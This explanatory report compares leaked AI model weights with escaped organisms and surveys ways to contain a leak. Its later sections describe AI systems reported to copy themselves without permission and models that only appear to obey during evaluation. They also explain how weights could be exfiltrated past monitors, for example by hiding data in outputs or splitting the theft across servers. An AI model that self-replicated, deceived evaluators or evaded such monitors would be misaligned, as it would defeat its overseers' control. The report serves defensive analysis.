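Meta detected the leak almost at once but was slower to respond. A few days later, Analytics India Magazine found the torrent still working and no sign that Meta had acted. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

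Users had meanwhile put the model on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. Meta sent takedown requests, but these could work only if a website's operator was willing to comply, and they could not remove files from private computers. Developers kept downloading converted copies from Hugging Face for months.

People also began to modify the model. On 13 March, about ten days after the leak, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They held back its weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. Other academics soon got round the licence by publishing only the differences between their model's weights and LLaMA's. Anyone who already had LLaMA, with or without permission, could add these differences to its weights to recreate the new model.

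Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA* makes a similar complaint, that conscientious researchers would obey the licence while bad actors used the leaked copy.

They were right about the first few weeks, when Stanford was withholding Alpaca and 4chan users were writing installation guides. But many of the people who ignored the licence were hobbyists with no harmful purpose. In the clearest early example of misuse, a 4chan user built a chatbot from LLaMA and others prompted it to produce hate speech. This is poor evidence that the leak caused harm, because he said he had obtained his copy legitimately.

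Meta stopped trying to restrict this kind of model in July 2023, when it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. That left little reason to pursue copies of the weaker, leaked version, much as Australia's official releases of the rabbit virus ended any remaining interest in removing the virus.

### NovelAI and Mistral

NovelAI sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. In October 2022, days after the company launched its image generator, an intruder broke into its code repositories, and the generator's weights were soon circulating as a torrent. The company announced the breach the next day but could not recall the files.

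Hobbyists then merged the stolen weights with other models of the same structure by averaging the corresponding numbers. In a merge that is 30 per cent stolen model, each number is 0.3 times the stolen value plus 0.7 times the other model's. Many popular models for drawing anime characters probably descend partly from NovelAI's. Deleting every copy of the original file would not change these merged models, just as netting escaped salmon does not remove the genes they have already passed to wild fish.

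On 28 January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it behaved like the private models of Mistral, a French AI company. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model.

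Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, but the company didn't demand that Hugging Face take the model down. Users had already converted the compressed files back into a format suitable for further training, and they later built new models from them.

| Leak | Who passed on the weights | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | An intruder | Announced the breach |
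| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Probably an approved recipient | Sent takedown requests, then published a successor |
| Mistral's Miqu, 2024 | A customer's employee | Confirmed the leak and suggested a credit |

Two of the three leaks therefore probably came from people who had the files with the developer's permission. Three leaks are a small sample, biased towards those that somebody wanted to publicise. A government or a rival company that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to post them on 4chan, so the public record can't rule out a secret theft from a leading laboratory.

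Mistral's case may also make containing a leak look more hopeless than it is, because Miqu was an old model that the company had little commercial reason to protect. No developer in these cases tried everything it could have, such as suing the people who hosted copies, so the cases are weak evidence about what a determined response could achieve. They are better evidence of how fast leaked weights spread, since many people had copies of each model before its developer responded.

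### The incidents of October 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It had been there for about two days, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, the FBI arrested an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

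*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) describes how OpenAI identified its suspect. Security cameras had shown the engineer, who didn't have permission to use the room, near it nearly a dozen times in September. OpenAI then put a camera inside, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television. Staff also opened an unattended bag and found a similar device next to the engineer's wallet and identification.

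OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors later alleged that the engineer had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). Both statements could be true, since the confidential files may have been documents such as plans or slide decks. But a company's first account of what it has lost is provisional, especially at the start of an investigation.

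A judge released the engineer on a $1 million bond. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to reverse that decision because they thought ties to the Saudi government gave the engineer a reason to flee.

If the allegations are true, OpenAI for more than a year employed an engineer who was working against the company. That possible insider threat is more worrying than the hidden microphone, which can't copy weights and so hardly counts as a near miss for a weight leak.

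In the other incident, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, ran a test that Anthropic had not arranged, using AI agents to look for a way into Anthropic's systems. The agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. The systems they reached included sales, human resources and IT, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

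The exposed material included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. It also said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, its AI model. Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was, and Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules of its scheme for reporting security flaws.

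A company presumably guards its most valuable file more closely than its payroll records, so getting into the records doesn't show that an attacker could copy the file. Still, the intrusion took twelve hours, which shows how fast an attack can now move. Most of the responses to the earlier leaks took longer than that to begin.

### Can anyone withdraw published weights?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide more evidence on withdrawal. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can remove that training and share the result.

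In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The figure probably includes many versions of the same few originals, and it misses any modified model with a different label. It gives a rough idea of how many variants can appear when weights are public.

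Hugging Face bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it removed one that its creator had openly marketed for cyberattacks. The same creator's other modified models stayed on the site, including one updated in November, and other people also offered models for cyberattacks. The company didn't explain why it had removed one and left the others up.

This is evidence of limited effort as much as limited ability. Hugging Face controls its own servers and could delete thousands of labelled models. But it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded, and anyone with the original open-weight model could remove the safeguards again.

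Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards replies that a model without them only answers questions, and that most of those questions don't show what the user intends. Both points can be true, but Woodward's matters more for deciding what a website should host, because many would-be attackers have little skill or patience.

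Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which one open-weight model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, the same model complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed.

### Copying a model without taking the file

Distillation is different from a weight leak, although people sometimes describe it as theft of a model. In distillation, a developer trains a less capable AI model on the answers of a larger one, as Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* explains. The developer needs only an account that can query the larger model, and does not obtain its weights.

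In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling AI models on a huge scale since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) over millions of requests. They also allegedly shared subscriptions between teams and sent requests through intermediaries to hide where the requests came from.

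The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, which is hard to check from outside. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of answers taken from other models would be less than 0.1 per cent of the total. But a small number of good worked answers can matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns to reason through problems. The agencies may therefore be right about distillation's importance, though the volume of text alone doesn't show it.

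A distilled model is also an imperfect copy, whereas someone who obtains leaked weights has the full model immediately. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes an April White House memorandum that said the imitators could not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models.

The original developer has a better chance of interrupting distillation than of interrupting a leak. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), distillation takes millions of queries, all of which pass through a service that the developer or its partners run. They can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts while the campaign is still under way. They can't take back the answers already given, though, and several of the accused companies publish their weights, so anyone can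 now download whatever those models learned from American ones.

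## In what respects do leaked weights resemble escaped organisms?

Leaked weights can become established more easily than almost any escaped animal, because one complete copy is enough and can reach any country within hours or days. But a file doesn't reproduce on its own. People have to copy it, pay for the machines that run it and keep wanting to use it, so much of what biologists know about population growth applies only loosely. It would apply much better to an AI system that copied itself.

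### Founders, distance and age

A leaked file can spread from a single copy, as the marbled crayfish can from a single animal, because neither needs a mate. A second copy does nothing to help the first one multiply, so copying has no Allee effect. A torrent can still stall if so few people share it that they don't have all the pieces between them, and programmers may not bother to support a model that hardly anyone uses. Neither problem destroys a complete copy on somebody's hard drive.

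The chance that one copy of the weights founds a lasting population, p in the establishment formula, depends mainly on who has the copy. Whoever posted LLaMA on a message board wanted strangers to have it, whereas a government that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep them secret. The government's copy might never spread, so it would not count as established, but the developer still couldn't get it back.

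Distance hardly matters, because a file's download time depends on its size and the speed of the connection. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.5 terabytes, which takes about 33 hours to download at 100 megabits a second, whether the source is in the next street or on another continent. Delay after a leak is therefore harmful because more people download the file, and the earlier calculations about a growing circle of land don't apply.

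Stored weights don't age. Drives fail and people delete old files, but a fresh copy is identical to the first. Suppose 1,000 people have a leaked model, nobody makes another copy, and each holder has a 50 per cent chance of deleting it each year. After ten years, there would still be a 62 per cent chance that at least one copy was left. The nearest biological equivalents are dormant, such as weed seeds in the soil, or the influenza virus that reappeared in 1977, probably after about two decades in a freezer.

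### Machines, money and choice

A model needs hardware roughly as an animal needs a suitable climate. At 1.5 terabytes, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit on an ordinary external drive, but running it would take at least 19 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting working space. One such chip was enough for the largest LLaMA. Far more people can therefore store a very large model than can run it.

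People can overcome this barrier by renting chips by the hour, an option that an escaped animal in water too cold for it doesn't have. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that one long test of hacking ability cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, compared with about $85 for either of two closed models from Anthropic. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices. Reputable companies might refuse to host a stolen model, so hardware probably restricts a leaked model more than a published one of the same size.

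People also decide whether to run a model. People helped spread African queen bees, farmed carp and the rabbit virus, but those organisms kept multiplying whether or not anyone still wanted them. If everybody lost interest in a leaked model, the copies would sit unused.

| Factor | Escaped organism | Leaked weights |
|---|---|---|
| Number needed to start | Often dozens, occasionally one | One complete copy |
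| Allee effect | Possible when numbers are small | None in copying |
| Distance | Slows the spread | Hardly matters |
| Age | Every individual dies | A copy lasts as long as someone keeps it on a working drive |
| Reproduction | By itself | Only when people copy the file |
| Surroundings | Climate, food and habitat | Hardware, electricity and software |
| Rivals | Other species | Newer models |

### A file that people store and share

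For a file that people only keep and pass on, the most useful biological findings are about removal. Trappers eradicated coypus from Britain because they could reach all the animals and keep searching until none were left. Nobody can do that with files on private computers. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that private copies remain and, if they do, each search has a 1 per cent chance of finding one. By the formula for surveys that find nothing, 50 fruitless searches would lower the chance that copies remain only to 84 per cent.

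The findings about cooperation also apply to leaked weights. New Zealand's farmers spread the rabbit virus after their government had decided against using it, and a takedown that depends on people's help will likewise fail if enough of them want the model.

Biologists' knowledge of climate, breeding speed and evolution is of little use for understanding leaked weights. The copies that survive a takedown request are identical to the deleted ones and happen to be stored in safer places.

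### A model that people modify and redistribute

Once people modify a leaked model and share the results, as hobbyists did when they merged NovelAI's stolen weights into new models, farmed salmon and Africanized bees become the better comparison. However, farmed ancestry in a wild salmon population can fade once the escapes stop, whereas the original weights survive alongside the modified versions, and anyone who has them can start again from them.

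Research on species' traits may help a little to predict which leaked models will spread. Animals that live around people do especially well abroad, and the nearest equivalent among AI models may be one small enough to run on a common gaming graphics card. This is a guess from analogy, and three public leaks are too few to test it.

Modified models vary, and people copy some versions more than others. This is closer to breeding livestock than to natural selection, because people decide which versions to keep.

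### A system that copies itself

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) reports that some current AI systems have copied themselves in experiments without human help or permission. A system that did this outside an experiment would be the closest match to an escaped organism, especially a virus. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) makes the comparison to a virus because a language model depends on its surroundings to run it, as a virus depends on a host cell.

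Growth rates and delays in responding would then matter as they do in an outbreak. Defenders would have one advantage over people searching for stored files, because a running model uses chips and electricity that somebody is paying for. But a single stored copy could restart the spread.

Even a system that copied itself would not necessarily evolve. *Self-Replicating Language Models* points out that a language model, unlike any organism, can set its mutation rate to zero. If every copy is exact, there is no variation for natural selection to act on.

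### The argument about evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, consider what would happen if the copies did vary. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists and Steels is an AI researcher, and their paper appeared in the journal PNAS in April 2026. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, helps to fill in the steps of the argument:

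1. Evolution by natural selection needs things that multiply, pass on their traits and differ in ways that affect how many copies they leave. AI systems may soon meet these conditions.
2. Where people control which systems multiply, they can choose the traits, as breeders do. In an open environment nobody chooses, and selection favours whatever multiplies best, including by cheating and deception.
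3. Breeding made farm animals easier to control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system to deceive people and escape.
4. Unless control over reproduction is perfect, it selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape it.
5. AI could evolve faster than organisms do, because a system can pass on what it has learned and improve its own design.
6. An efficient self-copying system would eventually take resources that people need. It would not have to be more intelligent than people to harm them, just as the rabies virus isn't.

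They conclude that people must keep central and complete control over the reproduction of AI systems.

There is good evidence that selection in an open environment can produce cheats. In Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, parasites evolved without anyone designing them. But Tierra's programs were built to copy themselves and stayed inside their simulation, so they provide little evidence about whether commercial AI systems are close to doing the same.

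The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, thinks leaked weights do not closely resemble escaped organisms. Müller and colleagues had argued that open-weight models already live in something like an ecosystem, because they are easy to copy and many users shape which versions succeed. Boudry answers that selection by many users is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced today's crops and breeds without any central plan, and the owners' differing tastes made dogs more varied.

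Boudry has the stronger argument in this exchange for leaked weights as people use them now. Hobbyists choose which modified models to copy, and the models don't multiply unless someone copies them. This is only partly reassuring because some people may, as Boudry accepts, choose a model for its usefulness in attacks, and the danger then comes from those people.

Boudry's answer on intelligence is less convincing. He points out that chess programs are no harder to control now that they far outplay grandmasters. But a chess program only chooses moves, while developers build AI agents to write software and act on other computers. Müller and colleagues also reply that testers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. If a dangerous failure occurred once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 independent tests would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

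In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This is true, but a breeder could watch how one litter turned out before producing many more, while millions of people may use the same AI model within days of its release.

The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Boudry objects that this ignores the benefits lost under a ban, and gives nuclear power as an example. But he supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents, so the disagreement is mostly about how near the danger is.

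### Does imperfect control select for escape?

Imperfect control of a self-copying system could make the remaining copies harder to find. Suppose a million copies are running, and 100 of them have an inherited trait that makes them hard to find. In each round, defenders delete 90 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the hard-to-find ones, and the survivors then double in number. After six rounds, about 64 ordinary copies and 100 hard-to-find ones remain, so the share with the trait has risen from 0.01 per cent to about 61 per cent.

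The same calculation shows that imperfect control can be well worth having, since it cuts the total from a million to about 164. But more rounds of the same treatment would never eliminate every copy, because the hard-to-find ones multiply as fast as defenders delete them.

Antibiotic resistance is the usual biological example of such selection, but how people apply a control also affects how quickly the control fails. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, a 2017 paper on drug resistance, describes a common view in agriculture that chemicals stay effective longer when farmers use them to contain pests instead of trying to eradicate them, but according to the paper's own analysis, containment sometimes fails sooner. Müller and colleagues are therefore probably right about the direction of selection, but its speed will depend on the case.

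*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) formally models AI systems that can obey human demands, ignore them, only appear to obey during evaluation, or multiply through channels that people don't control. The last two are different failures of control, because better tests should help against systems that only appear to obey but would do nothing about a system that multiplies where nobody tests it.

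A stored file doesn't vary or multiply by itself, so none of this applies to it. With modified models, people do the adapting. For example, if a website deleted every model whose label advertised missing safeguards, uploaders could change the labels.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the general warning but object that regulators can't act on it without something to measure. They would check whether a system can copy itself, whether changes persist in later copies (inheritance), what produces variation, what favours some variants over others (selection), and which outside resources the system can reach. A stored file has none of these five properties, while a self-copying system could have all of them. A family of modified models has inheritance, variation and selection, but people supply all three and do the copying.

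### Indicators from ecology

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), listed by RAND, an American research organisation, also draws on biology. It derives three indicators of AI risk from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems. It presents these indicators as illustrations of a method, and discusses the limits of its analysis and possible improvements to AI governance.

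Any indicator of this kind would be hard to use on a leak, because population models need counts and growth rates, and nobody can count private copies of a file. Download totals don't help much, since one person may download a model five times and another may share one download with a whole office. Growth rates are unreliable too, because one person posting the file can change them overnight. Ecological indicators should work better for running systems, which companies that rent out chips could at least try to count.

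### Does a leaked model become obsolete?

A stored model doesn't deteriorate, but it falls behind newer models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag from the release of the first publicly available closed model to match its score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind. A leaked model would fall behind in the same way.

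The gap seems wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported results from the research group Epoch AI for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Timing may explain some of the difference from Raschka's figure, because Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out about five months after that model, within the four to seven months AISI had estimated in July.

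These gaps help estimate how much harm a leak adds. Suppose criminals would do $1 million of damage a day with a model that had a certain capability and no safeguards. If a leak gave them that model three months before an equally capable open-weight model appeared, it would add about $90 million of damage, and if it came seven months before, about $210 million. The damage might continue after the open-weight model appeared, but that model would have made it possible anyway.

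The calculation leaves out how defenders use the time. AISI describes the gap as a chance for people with access to the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools. A leak shortens that time, and releasing a newer model doesn't restore it. The lead could also be longer than the published figures suggest because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief might take one of those.

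An obsolete model can still do harm. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on a web browser, even though it was months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. Old attacks tend to stop working as people update their software, but many computers go without updates for years.

Obsolescence does not remove copies either. People can keep a superseded model, modify it and run it more cheaply as hardware improves. If they abandon it for a better open-weight model, the capability remains available. Similarly, *Caulerpa taxifolia* nearly disappeared from the Ligurian coast while a related seaweed kept spreading. A leaked model would keep its value for longer if developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, because it would have fewer free alternatives.

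## What could contain a leak of model weights?

The best chance to contain a leak is before the weights leave the developer's computers. Companies can make theft slower and easier to notice, and researchers have tested some ways of doing this on small models. Once strangers are sharing complete copies, nobody has a way to remove them all, and people can only limit how widely others use the model and how much harm it does.

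### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND (2024) consulted about thirty experts and described five levels of security, defined by the attackers a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Log who opens the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Cap the number of people with access |
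| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Limit outgoing data in hardware |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on an isolated network |

Good security on one copy of the weights achieves little if a thief can reach a less secure copy. RAND therefore recommends keeping all copies on a few monitored systems. At security level 3, several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each new copy.

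Level 3 also restricts access to the weights. Up to 100 people could run their own code on them under an output limit, 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. The reasoning behind these limits resembles the formula for released animals. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or having their account used to steal them, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 63 per cent with 1,000 people, 10 per cent with 100 and 2 per cent with 20.

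Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Colleagues can catch some insiders who steal data, but probably not most. According to a US Department of Defense report that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data.

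### Encryption tied to the hardware

Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker who controls that computer can copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. A protected part of the chip creates the key and never releases it, so a thief who copied the encrypted file could not use it. Only approved code can run in that part of the chip, and it outputs only the model's answers.

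RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step. In mid-2024, however, the technology was not ready for routine use on AI chips, and existing versions did not protect against tampering with the chip itself.

### Slowing the transfer

A file of S bytes takes 8S/r seconds to send over a connection that carries r bits per second. One terabyte therefore takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about nine days at ten megabits per second.

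The slower connection gives security staff nine days, rather than an afternoon, to notice the theft. The extra time helps only if an alarm goes off and someone has the authority to cut the connection. Time alone was not enough in Monaco, where aquarium staff had years to pull up a square metre of seaweed but did not.

The calculation also assumes that the thief needs the whole file. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief would store each parameter in four bits and might need only part of the model. It suggests treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. The table shows the effect on a one-terabyte model that normally uses 16 bits per parameter:

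| What the thief takes | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full file, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 285 years |
| A four-bit version, 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 71 years |
| A tenth of the file, 100 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 29 years |

The limit in the last column is RAND's example for servers where researchers run their own code. RAND also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, with at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need about 21 years to copy out the four-bit version, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only five months. The company therefore has to limit the total amount of data that leaves, as well as the amount each researcher can take.

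Limiting how fast each server can send data may not contain a leak if an attacker can use many servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 servers. If each server could send ten megabits per second, the theft would take 80 seconds. A limit on network traffic also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

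A strict limit on outgoing data can disrupt ordinary business. At level 4, the data leaving a protected site each year could total only about 5 per cent of the size of the weights, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. Rinberg and colleagues say that companies running AI models often move hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres every day, so a busy site could use up a year's allowance within days.

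This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about transfer limits, which some called extremely useful and easy to live with and others called ineffective and very disruptive. A tight limit is practical for a research server that sends out little data, but not for a public chatbot. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes strict upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defences, but even these have to leave room for legitimate users.

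### Alarms during a theft

An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights inside the model's ordinary answers. Rinberg and colleagues tested a way to detect this. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using a number called a seed. A separate, trusted computer with the same seed can check whether an honest server would have chosen the same tokens. Small differences between machines make some variation normal, which leaves the attacker a little room to hide data.

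On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of what they could hide without it. For a one-terabyte model on a server that sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing the weights would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The tests used models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones, and the check covers only this way of getting weights out.

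Frequent checking leads to false alarms. A test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate will almost certainly produce at least one if staff run it 1,000 times. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by keeping a running score, which starts at 1 and rises when the answers look suspicious. If the server is honest, the score has no tendency to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts.

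In tests on four models, this alarm quickly caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed. Some attackers who knew it escaped detection for 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At that rate, stealing a large model may be impractical, but an attacker could still steal a small secret such as a password.

RAND also lists decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when anyone opens it. Many experts think decoys are ineffective.

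### Tracing the copy and warning others

A developer can put a different mark in each copy it hands out, so that a leaked file can be traced to the person or company that received it. Such marks did not stop the leaked LLaMA and Mistral files from spreading. They probably work best as a deterrent. People can weaken them by retraining the model or averaging it with another.

Quickly warning file-hosting websites could help for a short time. The developer could send them a hash of the leaked file, a short code calculated from its exact contents, and they could block any upload that matches. But changing a single parameter changes the hash, so a rounded or otherwise modified version would get through. No developer seems to have tested such a system on a real leak.

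### When does the eradication window close?

If one thief has the only stolen copy and keeps it private, eradication may be possible for months. Police can seize the drives of an employee they have identified, much as officials could quarantine the few people who caught SARS in laboratories. But the police couldn't be sure that the employee hadn't made a second copy. If a foreign government has the file, it is probably already too late for eradication, although that government may keep the weights to itself.

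The time available to stop a public torrent depends on the size of the file. The first person to share it has to upload every piece at least once before anyone else can have a complete copy. For a 1.5-terabyte file, the upload takes about 33 hours at 100 megabits per second. If the internet provider disconnects the sharer before then, everyone else has an incomplete file. For a 14-gigabyte file, the size of the smallest LLaMA at two bytes per parameter, it takes about 19 minutes, and no developer is likely to respond in time.

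The chance of removing every complete copy falls quickly as the number of copies grows. Suppose investigators had a 99 per cent chance of deleting any given copy, which is far better than anyone has managed. They would have a 90 per cent chance of deleting all of 10 copies, a 37 per cent chance with 100, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance with 1,000.

### After public spread

Major hosts can still remove the model from their own sites, which makes it harder for unskilled attackers to find. This is suppression, like trapping coypus in Italy, and the hosts have to keep doing it.

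Governments could also restrict access to the chips that run large models. Proposals include registering advanced chips, building in features that reveal their location, and requiring companies that rent out chips to check their customers. These measures would be better at limiting how many copies run at once than at stopping a single user. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 19 chips, few enough to escape notice, but running 1,000 copies at once would take 19,000. Nobody has tested such controls against a leaked model.

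The law mainly deters people the authorities can identify and arrest. In the United States, stealing a trade secret can bring up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. That may worry an employee, but a foreign intelligence officer is unlikely to face an American court. Information generally stops being a trade secret once it is widely known, so the developer has a weaker case against people who download the weights later.

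The remaining defence is to strengthen whatever people might use the leaked model to attack. The developer still has the model, so it can use it to search important software for exploitable flaws and warn the software's makers. If a million computers had such a flaw and owners fixed half of the remaining ones each week, 62,500 would still be vulnerable after four weeks. Software companies fix flaws this way every day, so the method is well tested, though not as a response to a weight leak.

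### What companies have promised

In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 security was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an earlier talk, put most laboratories at level 2 or 3 and estimated that level 5 might take five years of research and a huge investment.

Companies have since made more specific promises. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for its most capable model, including preliminary limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop the most capable state hackers. Google DeepMind's safety framework from the same year recommends security levels based on RAND's, with stricter levels for more dangerous capabilities.

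In November 2026 Anthropic went further and postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says it will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, or how well it behaves as people intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay.

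*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay protects only weights that don't exist yet. Anthropic's current models depend on the security it already has, and the next one will be safer only if the extra time produces better defences.

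### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for each model and the equipment that holds it. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

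Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to defend against insiders and outside attackers other than states, and to report a serious security breach, such as weight theft, within five days of learning about it. LLaMA was running on strangers' computers within three days of its leak, so a developer that wants to contain a leak has to warn hosts and police long before the five-day deadline.

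Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants governments to go further and block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improve to match. To carry out this proposal, regulators would first need a reliable way to measure both capability and security.

### Is the protection worth its cost?

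The security measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration were also the most controversial among RAND's experts. They would hinder some safety research, because popular software for studying how models work internally gives researchers full access to the weights, and level 3 would forbid that access outside an isolated network.

Some people doubt that guarding a closed model's weights brings enough benefit when open-weight models are only months behind, since it would delay public access to a similar model by only those months. The EU's code partly reflects this reasoning by exempting a model from its security commitments if people can already download a more capable one.

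There are also good reasons to want open models. In July 2026 dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict such models. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes the letter's argument that open systems make AI "more accessible, adaptable and widely available". It also quotes Harry Godfrey, who represents smaller technology firms, as saying a ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies.

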